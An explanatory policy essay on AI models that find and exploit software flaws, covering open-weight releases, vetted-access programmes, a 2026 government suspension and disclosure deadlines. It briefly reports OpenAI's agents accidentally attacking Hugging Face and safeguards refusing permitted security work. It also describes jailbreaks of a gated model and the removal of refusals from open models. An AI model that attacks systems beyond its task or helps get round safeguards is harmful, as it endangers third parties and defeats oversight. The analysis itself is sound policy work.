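A thief who copied a model's parameters would have the model itself, not an approximation. Theft is the only route with no lag, because someone could steal a model before its release, or steal one that its developer never intends to release. The developer could not monitor the stolen copy or switch it off. A government that stole a model would probably try to keep it to itself but might fail, as the US National Security Agency did when a group called the Shadow Brokers published its hacking tools.

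Nobody appears to have traced any of the open models of 2026 to stolen parameters, but theft is still a concern because the parameters are valuable. The main defence is ordinary security, done to a high standard. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025), the third draft of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI asked companies with the riskiest models to protect their parameters against theft, run programmes against insider threats, and meet the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND intends that level to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not the most capable state hackers, who have the most to gain from stealing an unreleased cyber model.

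### Better tools around weaker models

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that feeds code to a model and checks its answers. Anyone can improve a scaffold without changing the model, so a good one might make a weak public model as capable as a restricted one.

Within two days of Anthropic's April announcement, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, published a test of this idea in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, isolated the function (a self-contained block of code) containing each one, and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. Only one fully recovered the subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, called the OpenBSD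 code robust.

A reader then noticed that one of these models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the fix. Fort showed the repaired function to seven models, mostly three times each. Only one recognised every time that the code was safe, and three wrongly reported a flaw in all three runs. A model that calls everything vulnerable will never miss a flaw, so the eight detections out of eight are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. Fort describes his results as an upper bound on what the models could do unaided, because the prompts contained the right function and often a hint about where to look.

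Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured how much isolating the code helps. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs per model, first with the whole file containing the flaw and then with the function alone. The table counts runs in which the model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of how the flaw works.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone |
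|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 or 8 of 8 |

The models succeeded in three of 64 runs when given the whole file, and in more than half when given only the function. Gemini identified the right FreeBSD function every time when given it alone, but never explained the mechanism. (The table omits a fifth model, DeepSeek R1, because Semgrep's text and scores disagree about its results.) Even the whole-file test was easier than a real search, because somebody had already chosen the file from the tens of thousands in an operating system.

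David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a similar test at University College London with six flaws that Anthropic's model had found or very probably found. They gave three models the right file and told them nothing about the flaw. In 54 attempts the models proposed 53 candidates, of which six matched the intended flaw, five of them from GPT-5.5. The models usually settled early on a plausible candidate elsewhere in the file. The paper is less useful for comparing models, because the one it labels Claude Opus 4.7 has an identifier dated May 2025, which belongs to the much older Opus 4, and its Kimi K2 was also a 2025 version. Each attempt was also limited to only 15 minutes per stage.

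If finding the right function is most of the difficulty, a cheap model could check every function. In *System Over Model*, Fort tried this with a scanner of about 1,700 lines that sends every file to a small model and has the model check its own answers over several rounds. Using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, the scanner went through the 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. AISLE's staff, with AI help, reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The whole project, including other scans and tests, cost under $100 in model fees. But when Fort tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier, it reliably detected only a handful.

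The independent researcher clearbluejar then repeated the exercise in *System Over Model, Tested*, using two open models that each run on a single consumer graphics card. Both models seemed to miss the known flaw in a scan of about 50 FreeBSD files. When the researcher reran the relevant steps, one model found the flaw in 17 of 17 tries and the other kept it in 11 of 14, so the first result had been partly bad luck. False alarms were a bigger problem. One scan reported 30 flaws, but only one was real, and it was not the one the researcher was looking for. An added filtering stage cut the 30 to five, and it kept the known flaw each time the researcher fed it in separately. The total cost was about $12.

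The choice of model still matters with better scaffolding. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a system for finding logic errors across a whole codebase. It recovered 20 of 35 known flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 but only 14 with GPT-5.4, and the best competing method recovered 13. On narrow problems, though, a weaker model can do better. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* covers one class of web flaw, which lets a user reach another user's records. Mythos found 13.9% of these flaws, and 80% of its reports were correct. GPT-5.6 Terra found 29.4%, with 83.3% of its reports correct, for $2.84 a run. The open-weight GLM-5.2 also beat Mythos on both measures.

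All of these tests measure the ability to find flaws. Fort asked his models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave sensible answers, but he did not have them build and run an exploit. He suspects that Mythos Preview differs mainly in the creative part of building exploits. Scaffolding has therefore spread the ability to find flaws widely, but the evidence that it does the same for exploits is much weaker.

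This route also has the fewest controls. The scanner and the added filter are both free to download, and a competent programmer could rewrite either. A company that sells a closed model can watch for customers who submit entire codebases, but many of those customers are defenders, and the company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. Any limit therefore has to apply to the underlying model.

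### What ends when the parameters are public

A developer that runs its model as a service can read incoming requests, limit how many each customer makes, ban accounts and, in the worst case, take the model down. These controls work only while requests pass through its servers, so the developer loses them once people run their own copies. It can delete the file from its download page, but it cannot delete the copies. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. De Gregorio adds that investigators will struggle to tie an attack to a particular open model, since the attacker can switch off any watermark and keeps the only logs.

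Anyone who has a released model's parameters can train it further to remove its refusals, using far less computing power than the original training took. Developers add refusals late in training, largely by showing the model which requests to decline, and what the model knows about software stays in the parameters. Sometimes the safeguards are weak even without further training. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits, even though it seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

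Governments could ban the publication of open models. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios, according to Lawfare, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. A US ban would bind American developers, download sites and customers, but Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, and a ban would hardly deter a criminal who wanted one. Some legislative proposals go the other way. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi criticised a bill that would have imposed costly requirements on closed developers and none on open ones, arguing that such a law cannot deal with catastrophic cyber risks.

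### What remains possible before release

Developers and governments have more influence before a model's parameters are public, and can test the model first. De Gregorio would restrict only models that demonstrate particular abilities in tests, such as reliably building exploits for critical flaws. US policy is looser. According to The Next Web, an executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit their strongest models for government cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Companies may decline, and the government cannot block a release.

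Testing an open model is also harder than testing a closed one. The tester has to estimate what the model will do after others have removed its refusals, trained it further and built better scaffolds for it. AISI thought its own tests slightly underestimated open models because they did not include such tuning. For example, GLM-5.2 would have looked much safer in June than its descendant did in August.

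A developer can also delay an open release. Axios reported that Z.ai waited two weeks to publish GLM-5.3's parameters, which was an unusual admission that an open release could be dangerous. Two weeks is about a tenth of the time open models had taken to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Any safeguards Z.ai added may not have achieved much either. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, though Irregular may not have tested the published version. Users can also remove the safeguards.

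Delaying a model's release helps only if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first for this purpose. An open developer such as Z.ai could similarly offer its model to software maintainers for some months before publishing the parameters. But if competitors published first, it would lose customers, while most of the benefit of waiting would go to others. De Gregorio also suggests publishing most of a model while locking the riskiest parts, but concedes that this is technically difficult.

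Developers could intervene earlier by filtering exploit code and technical accounts of attacks out of the training data. The resulting model should be worse at writing exploits, and users could not restore the missing knowledge as easily as they remove a refusal. But if Anthropic is right that the ability grew out of general programming skill, a developer would have to remove a great deal of ordinary code to suppress it, which would ruin the model for the work people buy it for. Users could also train the model on the missing material themselves. Filtering might make open models somewhat worse at writing exploits, but it probably wouldn't stop them from finding bugs.

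Of these measures, only agreements between governments could bind rivals in different countries. De Gregorio proposes common testing standards, faster sharing of intelligence about attacks, and norms against using AI for malicious cyber operations, but admits that enforcement would be difficult. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests building on existing bodies. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty has a scientific board that reviews new technology, and NATO has a cyber defence centre. Either could work with the national AI institutes, which would give governments earlier warning. An agreement on when a company may publish a model's parameters would have to include China, whose companies use open release to win customers from American ones.

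### The dispute over open models

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026), who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, calls keeping these abilities from attackers "an unwinnable battle" and thinks the attempt has already failed. His main example is a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The man was no expert, and he edited his own CV on the computer he was attacking from. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren doesn't think stricter safeguards are the answer, because legitimate security work can't be distinguished from crime without knowing the user's intent. He believes the same man could now manage with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-quality model on their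 own computer.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe is more alarmed but wants much the same policy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that the debate has to move beyond denying attackers access to the strongest models.

Uren's example supports his argument about routine break-ins, for which older models were clearly good enough. It is weaker evidence about finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them, the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Uren accepts that attackers cannot simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign, and that such a model mostly speeds up people who are already skilled. He may well be right that restrictions eventually fail, but that doesn't show whether a few months of restriction are worth having.

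AISI recognises that open models also have advantages, according to The Decoder. Organisations can run an open model privately, without sending their source code to a provider, and they can adapt it. It costs less, and no provider can change it or shut it off. Customers of closed models lost access in June, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from all customers, including defenders. The R Street Institute argues that vetted access favours large, well-known companies while attackers use open models anyway. It reasons that a bank is better placed than a criminal with the same model, because the bank can scan its own source code continuously and a patch closes a flaw for good. That assumes the bank has the staff to fix what it finds and controls the software it runs.

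The R Street Institute also cites Fort's test to claim that open models already match Mythos on certain flaws, but it doesn't mention that the models had received the right function in advance. In July, OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the attack showed why open models make cyber defence easier.

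Openness has also made independent research possible. Clearbluejar could check AISLE's results for about $12 in hosting fees, using models small enough to run free on a home graphics card. Most of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview are harder to check, and David and Gervais had to leave out many of the most dramatic ones because the evidence was not public.

In April, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, called the delay of six to 18 months before open models catch up "a total blessing". He argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that it left time to watch the frontier and still allowed a useful open ecosystem. By early autumn, he thought the delay had mattered less than people feared. He saw little evidence of harm, although GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and its parameters had been public for over a month. He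 wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open model in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, largely stands by his earlier claim but admits to being "nervous about it". He still thinks some warnings were exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals. But he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He thinks the word suits people who, like him, already expected AI to bring difficulties, but understates the change to anyone who did not. He now gives more credit to the safety researchers who predicted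 a period of instability. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The one Epoch AI made with GLM-5.3 works only if a Firefox user visits a website the attacker has prepared.

The October disclosures don't settle the matter either way. Reported flaws can rise because defenders are finding more of them, which is part of what supporters of open models want, and Lambert reads the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working. The timing of GLM-5.3's release weakens his evidence about a leak in April. Its parameters came out in late August, after defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. If the repairs made in those months reduced the harm from GLM-5.3, a quiet September was the intended result of the delay, and it can't show that an open release in April would have gone as well.

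## Restricting who may use the strongest closed models

The months before GLM-5.3 came out helped defenders only because some of them already had Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had given no one access to the model, the flaws would have stayed in place until somebody else's model found them.

*Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines differential access as a strategy of shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three versions of the strategy and recommends stricter ones for more dangerous models. Under "promote access", which suits lower-risk capabilities, the developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", the developer checks who its users are, controls what each of them can do and serves some defenders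 first. Under "deny by default", which IAPS reserves for the highest risks, only a few selected defenders can use the model.

Even the strictest form of differential access gives the model to somebody. Unlike secrecy, which works if attackers don't get the model, it works only if defenders pull further ahead of attackers, and access alone isn't enough for that. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who coined the term, point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that a hospital or a water utility also needs the staff, money and time to fit a new tool into its operations. They complain that people now use the term only for the part of the idea that restricts access.

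### Project Glasswing

The 2025 report suggested that AI developers form small, trusted coalitions with organisations at the centre of the software supply chain, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three joined Project Glasswing the following spring. Anthropic offered partners $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

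Partners have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so. The new partners are based in more than 15 countries, and many run power, water, healthcare or communications systems. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

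The company could not decide this entirely on its own. Earlier in the spring, the White House was reportedly fighting a plan to add 70 organisations, according to Just Security. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, attributes the opposition to security concerns. The June expansion was twice that size, and Anthropic said it followed several weeks of close work with the US government and others.

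At first partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. Some had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part. But many software products share components, so a flaw that one partner finds in its own product may also be in the products of companies outside the programme. Quartz reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. US banks with access have passed findings on to smaller banks without it.

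Partners still decide whether to share findings. The Next Web points out that the new terms let more people hear about findings but do not expand direct access to the model, so outsiders still depend on what members choose to look for and pass on.

### Programmes that vet each user

OpenAI gave access to far more people. It argues that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, so the best protection is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. It calls this policy "controlled acceleration". *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as of May 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group responsible for securing critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

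OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in a web framework. Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit demonstrating the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but declined to try it on a live target and offered a safer way to check for exposure. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live test and successfully ran it against a practice server.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and it was not much more capable. An attacker who got past the public model's safeguards would therefore have had most of the capability that OpenAI was holding back. This was not true of Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't query at all.

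Anthropic started its own Cyber Verification Program in mid-April, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. Members received fewer refusals from its Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October the programme has had three tiers, all of which include the stronger Mythos models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*). OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has a Blue tier and a Red tier. The table describes both programmes as of about the start of December 2026.

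| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models, for defensive work | Standard safeguards stay on for the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
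| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | No default cap on users; decision usually due in two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users; no target time; reviewed with the US government |

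Anthropic offers its strongest models at every tier but varies which tasks they will do, while OpenAI also varies which models have relaxed refusals.

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security testing firm applying for Red Team Access has to prove its standing, for example with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Organisations in this tier must also attest that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and replace their access keys at least every seven days. These rules are aimed at theft, because a criminal who stole a vetted user's key would have the same permissions as the user.

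Approved users still face checks and limits. Anthropic keeps members' data by default to look for misuse, and it requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, which leaves Anthropic less to examine. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and physical damage, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and turns on the reduced refusals only when the user asks for them.

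Companies can also sell a model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Since August, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They get a list of findings and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This seems the most promising way to reach organisations that could never pass a vetting process or wouldn't know what to ask, but it does little for researchers, who need to ask the model new questions.

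### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released essentially the same model under two names. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used and went on general sale.

Most of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the model when they detect a dangerous request or answer. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, in the hope of missing fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says that Fable 5's was much larger than in any previous launch. Users could therefore be refused help with ordinary security work. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards.

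A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one particular thing it should refuse, whereas a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, a universal jailbreak would give the public much of the capability meant only for the partners.

### The suspension of June 2026

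On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

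Lutnick relied on export-control law, which lets the government require licences for civilian technology with military or intelligence uses. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality when they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

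Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected the same day. The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that every model in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

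The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get the reported capabilities from other models after the suspension.

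Anthropic was defending its own product, though, and the government has not published its side. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. There is a case for acting before the facts are in, since officials could not know on 12 June whether the technique would stay narrow, and the model behind the safeguards was better at hacking than nearly all human experts. But such a precaution needs a quick procedure for reviewing and ending it, and none was in place.

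On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and a set of US organisations regained access. He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after an absence of nearly three weeks.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. They also note that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners.

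The affair showed that the US government can cut off customers around the world from a closed model within hours by sending one company a private letter saying that it needs a licence. Kessler confirmed that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by other departments. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, called the affair the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model, and complained that officials had published no technical threshold and offered no visible way to appeal.

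This also changes what "voluntary" means in the 2 June executive order on testing models before release. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary path. Lawmakers from both parties criticised the approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

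The power also has a clear limit. On 13 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were off, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the US government could not have switched off by sending a letter. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

### The argument for restriction, claim by claim

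Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer of AISLE, opposes restrictions but makes a fair case for them in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. Elite state hackers can already carry out sophisticated attacks, so the worry is that a strong model lets many more people do the same. Access controls won't stop the most determined attackers, but they raise costs and reduce the number of people who can quickly turn a new technique into a weapon.

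The argument for restricting access depends on four claims: that attackers have nothing equally good, that vetting can tell defenders from attackers, that the defenders who get the model are the ones whose work protects other people, and that the restriction will hold.

Whether attackers have an equal substitute for a restricted model depends on the task. For spotting flaws in a limited piece of code, they had one by June at the latest, when GLM-5.2 came out. For building exploits, they seem to have had none until GLM-5.3's parameters were released in late August. GPT-5.5 had been on general sale since April, but it was much weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. For long attacks on hardened networks, no public model comes near GPT-6.2 Astra. A sensible restriction would therefore loosen for each capability as substitutes arrive, which is roughly how OpenAI's tiers work. Ordinary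 vetted users get relaxed versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, while the Astra models stay in the higher tier.

Vetting is harder to judge. An ID check establishes who a person is but not what they intend, so Uren's objection that security work looks like crime until you know the purpose also applies here. A check does attach a real name to the account, which deters people who don't want to be caught. The fraudulent accounts that Chinese companies used for distillation got through ordinary sign-up, and requiring a passport and a live selfie would have made that much more expensive. However, many of the security controls that organisations promise are self-attested. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it turns away or how many approved users it later catches misusing the model, so outsiders cannot estimate how often vetting rejects legitimate users or approves malicious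 ones.

Software makers are the most convincing choice of defenders. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, including those outside Glasswing, so giving access to 50 well-chosen companies does far more good than giving it to 50 random ones. This access doesn't help much with flaws outside those companies' products, such as those in custom software at a utility or old equipment that no longer receives updates. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that developers design these programmes without a full view of the threats, because governments hold the classified intelligence about who is attacking what. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved at first, though the June expansion partly corrected this.

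At least one group has already got around these restrictions and gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. The article does not say what the group did with it. This kind of breach is bad but reversible, because the company can close the account and the intruders keep the model's outputs but not the model itself. Jailbreaks of a public version are similar, because the developer can patch its classifiers.

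Even if the developer makes no mistakes, a restriction can also lose its effect when a rival sells or publishes a comparable model. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Open models had caught up on building exploits before the six-month mark. Restricting the strongest models can therefore deny attackers an advantage for some months, mainly in building exploits and running long attacks, but the case for any particular restriction starts to weaken as soon as it takes effect.

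### Objections from defenders

Many of the complaints come from the people the programmes are meant to help. Defenders often have to exploit a flaw to learn how serious it is, and safeguards block that work. Baloo, of AISLE, thinks policymakers hurt security teams much more than they hinder attackers, who don't go through procurement. AISLE has a stake in open access, but Anthropic concedes part of the point by telling even approved members to expect some refusals of permitted work.

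Approval times vary by tier. AppSec Santa gives a first-hand account of being blocked in the morning, applying, and getting approval by the afternoon. A testing firm that needs to write exploits faces a wait of more than two weeks, which could be longer than the job it needs the model for. Anthropic reduces the disruption by giving applicants the lower tier while it considers them for the higher one. Faster reviews would help more, but they would also make mistakes more likely.

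Researchers who don't want to wait can download a Chinese model. Baloo says that open models give defenders powerful capabilities "on their terms". Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers have switched for this reason. Those who switch can still do useful work, since a flaw that GLM-5.3 finds is as real as one that Mythos finds. But they lose the strongest tools for the hardest work, and the American developer can no longer see how they use the capability. Monitoring that use was one of the reasons for restricting access.

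Small projects and poorer countries have a stronger complaint. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners in June, at most one for every thousand that will need the tools. The first partners were mostly large American firms, and European governments wondered why a private US company was making decisions that affected their national security. The programme's coverage of more than 15 countries is a start, but it leaves out most of the world, and organisations with few security staff are the least able to make up for not having these tools.

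Anthropic has responded by widening its lower tier, so an open-source maintainer can now apply for Defense Access as an individual on an ordinary paid plan. In August it also set up a $35 million fund, in credits for its models, to help secure open-source software. Credits don't pay for staff, and Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will provide that help either, because security firms have little reason to build products for scattered customers with small budgets. They want governments to fund tools for specific sectors and send engineers to install them. They cite a US programme that is investing more than $40 million, which is more than Anthropic's whole fund, in automated patching for hospitals.

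Some object to companies making these choices at all. CEPA observes that Anthropic acts like an unappointed regulator when it sets the terms of disclosure, access and deployment. Government control is the obvious alternative, but it went badly in June, when officials cut off defenders along with everyone else, on evidence they didn't publish. Anthropic says it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if Congress set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Published criteria and a right of appeal would improve the companies' own programmes too. At present, an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, but to the same company.

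### The precedent of encryption

Baloo also compares today's restrictions to the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. At the time, the government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Many shipped foreign customers a weakened version with keys short enough for a determined attacker to guess. Strong encryption spread anyway, because anyone could copy a program or publish the mathematics, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. But in 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using it.

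The comparison with encryption works better for open models than for closed ones. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, just as nobody could recall an encryption program once it was on a foreign server. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, which is why the June order worked so quickly. Encryption also mostly protects its users, whereas a model that builds exploits is directly useful for attacks, so the case for some control is stronger for these models than it was for encryption. But the encryption rules and the June order both sorted people by nationality, which is a very poor guide to whether somebody is an attacker, and both took protection away from foreigners who had done nothing wrong.

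A closer precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members agreed to control "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers undetected. They were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers pointed out that the wording could also cover anyone who sent a foreign software maker details of an exploit so that it could fix the flaw. After the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, the objections were so strong that the United States went back to renegotiate, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

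Controls on AI models could include exemptions like these from the start, such as letting vetted foreign defenders keep their access while officials investigate a jailbreak. The Wassenaar members took four years to agree on theirs. Open models catch up with closed ones in months, so a restriction may well have stopped mattering before an exemption added later takes effect.

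## Private reporting and disclosure deadlines

Anyone who finds a flaw, with or without a restricted model, has to decide whom to tell and when. Some researchers favour full disclosure, which means publishing everything to everyone at once. Most practise coordinated disclosure, as Joshua Rogers did with curl, and report the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning whoever makes the product. This used to be called "responsible disclosure", as in Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*.

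Keeping a flaw secret protects users while there is no fix for them to install. But secrecy also suits a vendor that would rather not pay for a fix, since its customers bear most of the risk and don't know about it. Finders therefore set a deadline for publishing the flaw, and the vendor knows that if it misses the deadline, the flaw will be public with no fix available.

The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for zero-days in Google's and other companies' software since 2014. In the team's early days, some vendors took more than six months to fix the bugs it reported. By 2019, vendors were fixing 97.7% of its reports within the deadline, according to team member Tim Willis. Other things may have helped too, but vendors had little reason to hurry before there was a deadline.

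Vendors and volunteer projects have to prepare for such reports. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends a team to handle them, a private place to develop the fix and a list of people to warn before release. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reassures volunteers that a private report is "a head start", not a breach. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell in the European Union to have a working disclosure policy and to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours since 11 September 2026.

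### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero has changed its disclosure rules several times, mostly to adjust what happens after a fix comes out. In 2019 it published the details after 90 days or when the vendor fixed the flaw, whichever came first. Some vendors complained that this exposed users who had not updated yet. In 2020 the team tried waiting the full 90 days even if the fix came early. Willis hoped that vendors would release fixes sooner to give users more time to install them. He also wanted better fixes, because some vendors had been "papering over the cracks" and attackers could revive an old exploit with minor changes.

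From 2021, Project Zero followed a *90+30 policy*, which gave a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor met the deadline, the team published the details of the flaw 30 days after the release. If it missed the deadline, the team published on day 90. A vendor that expected to finish by day 104 could ask for a grace period, in which case the team published on day 120. When attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90, with a possible grace period of three.

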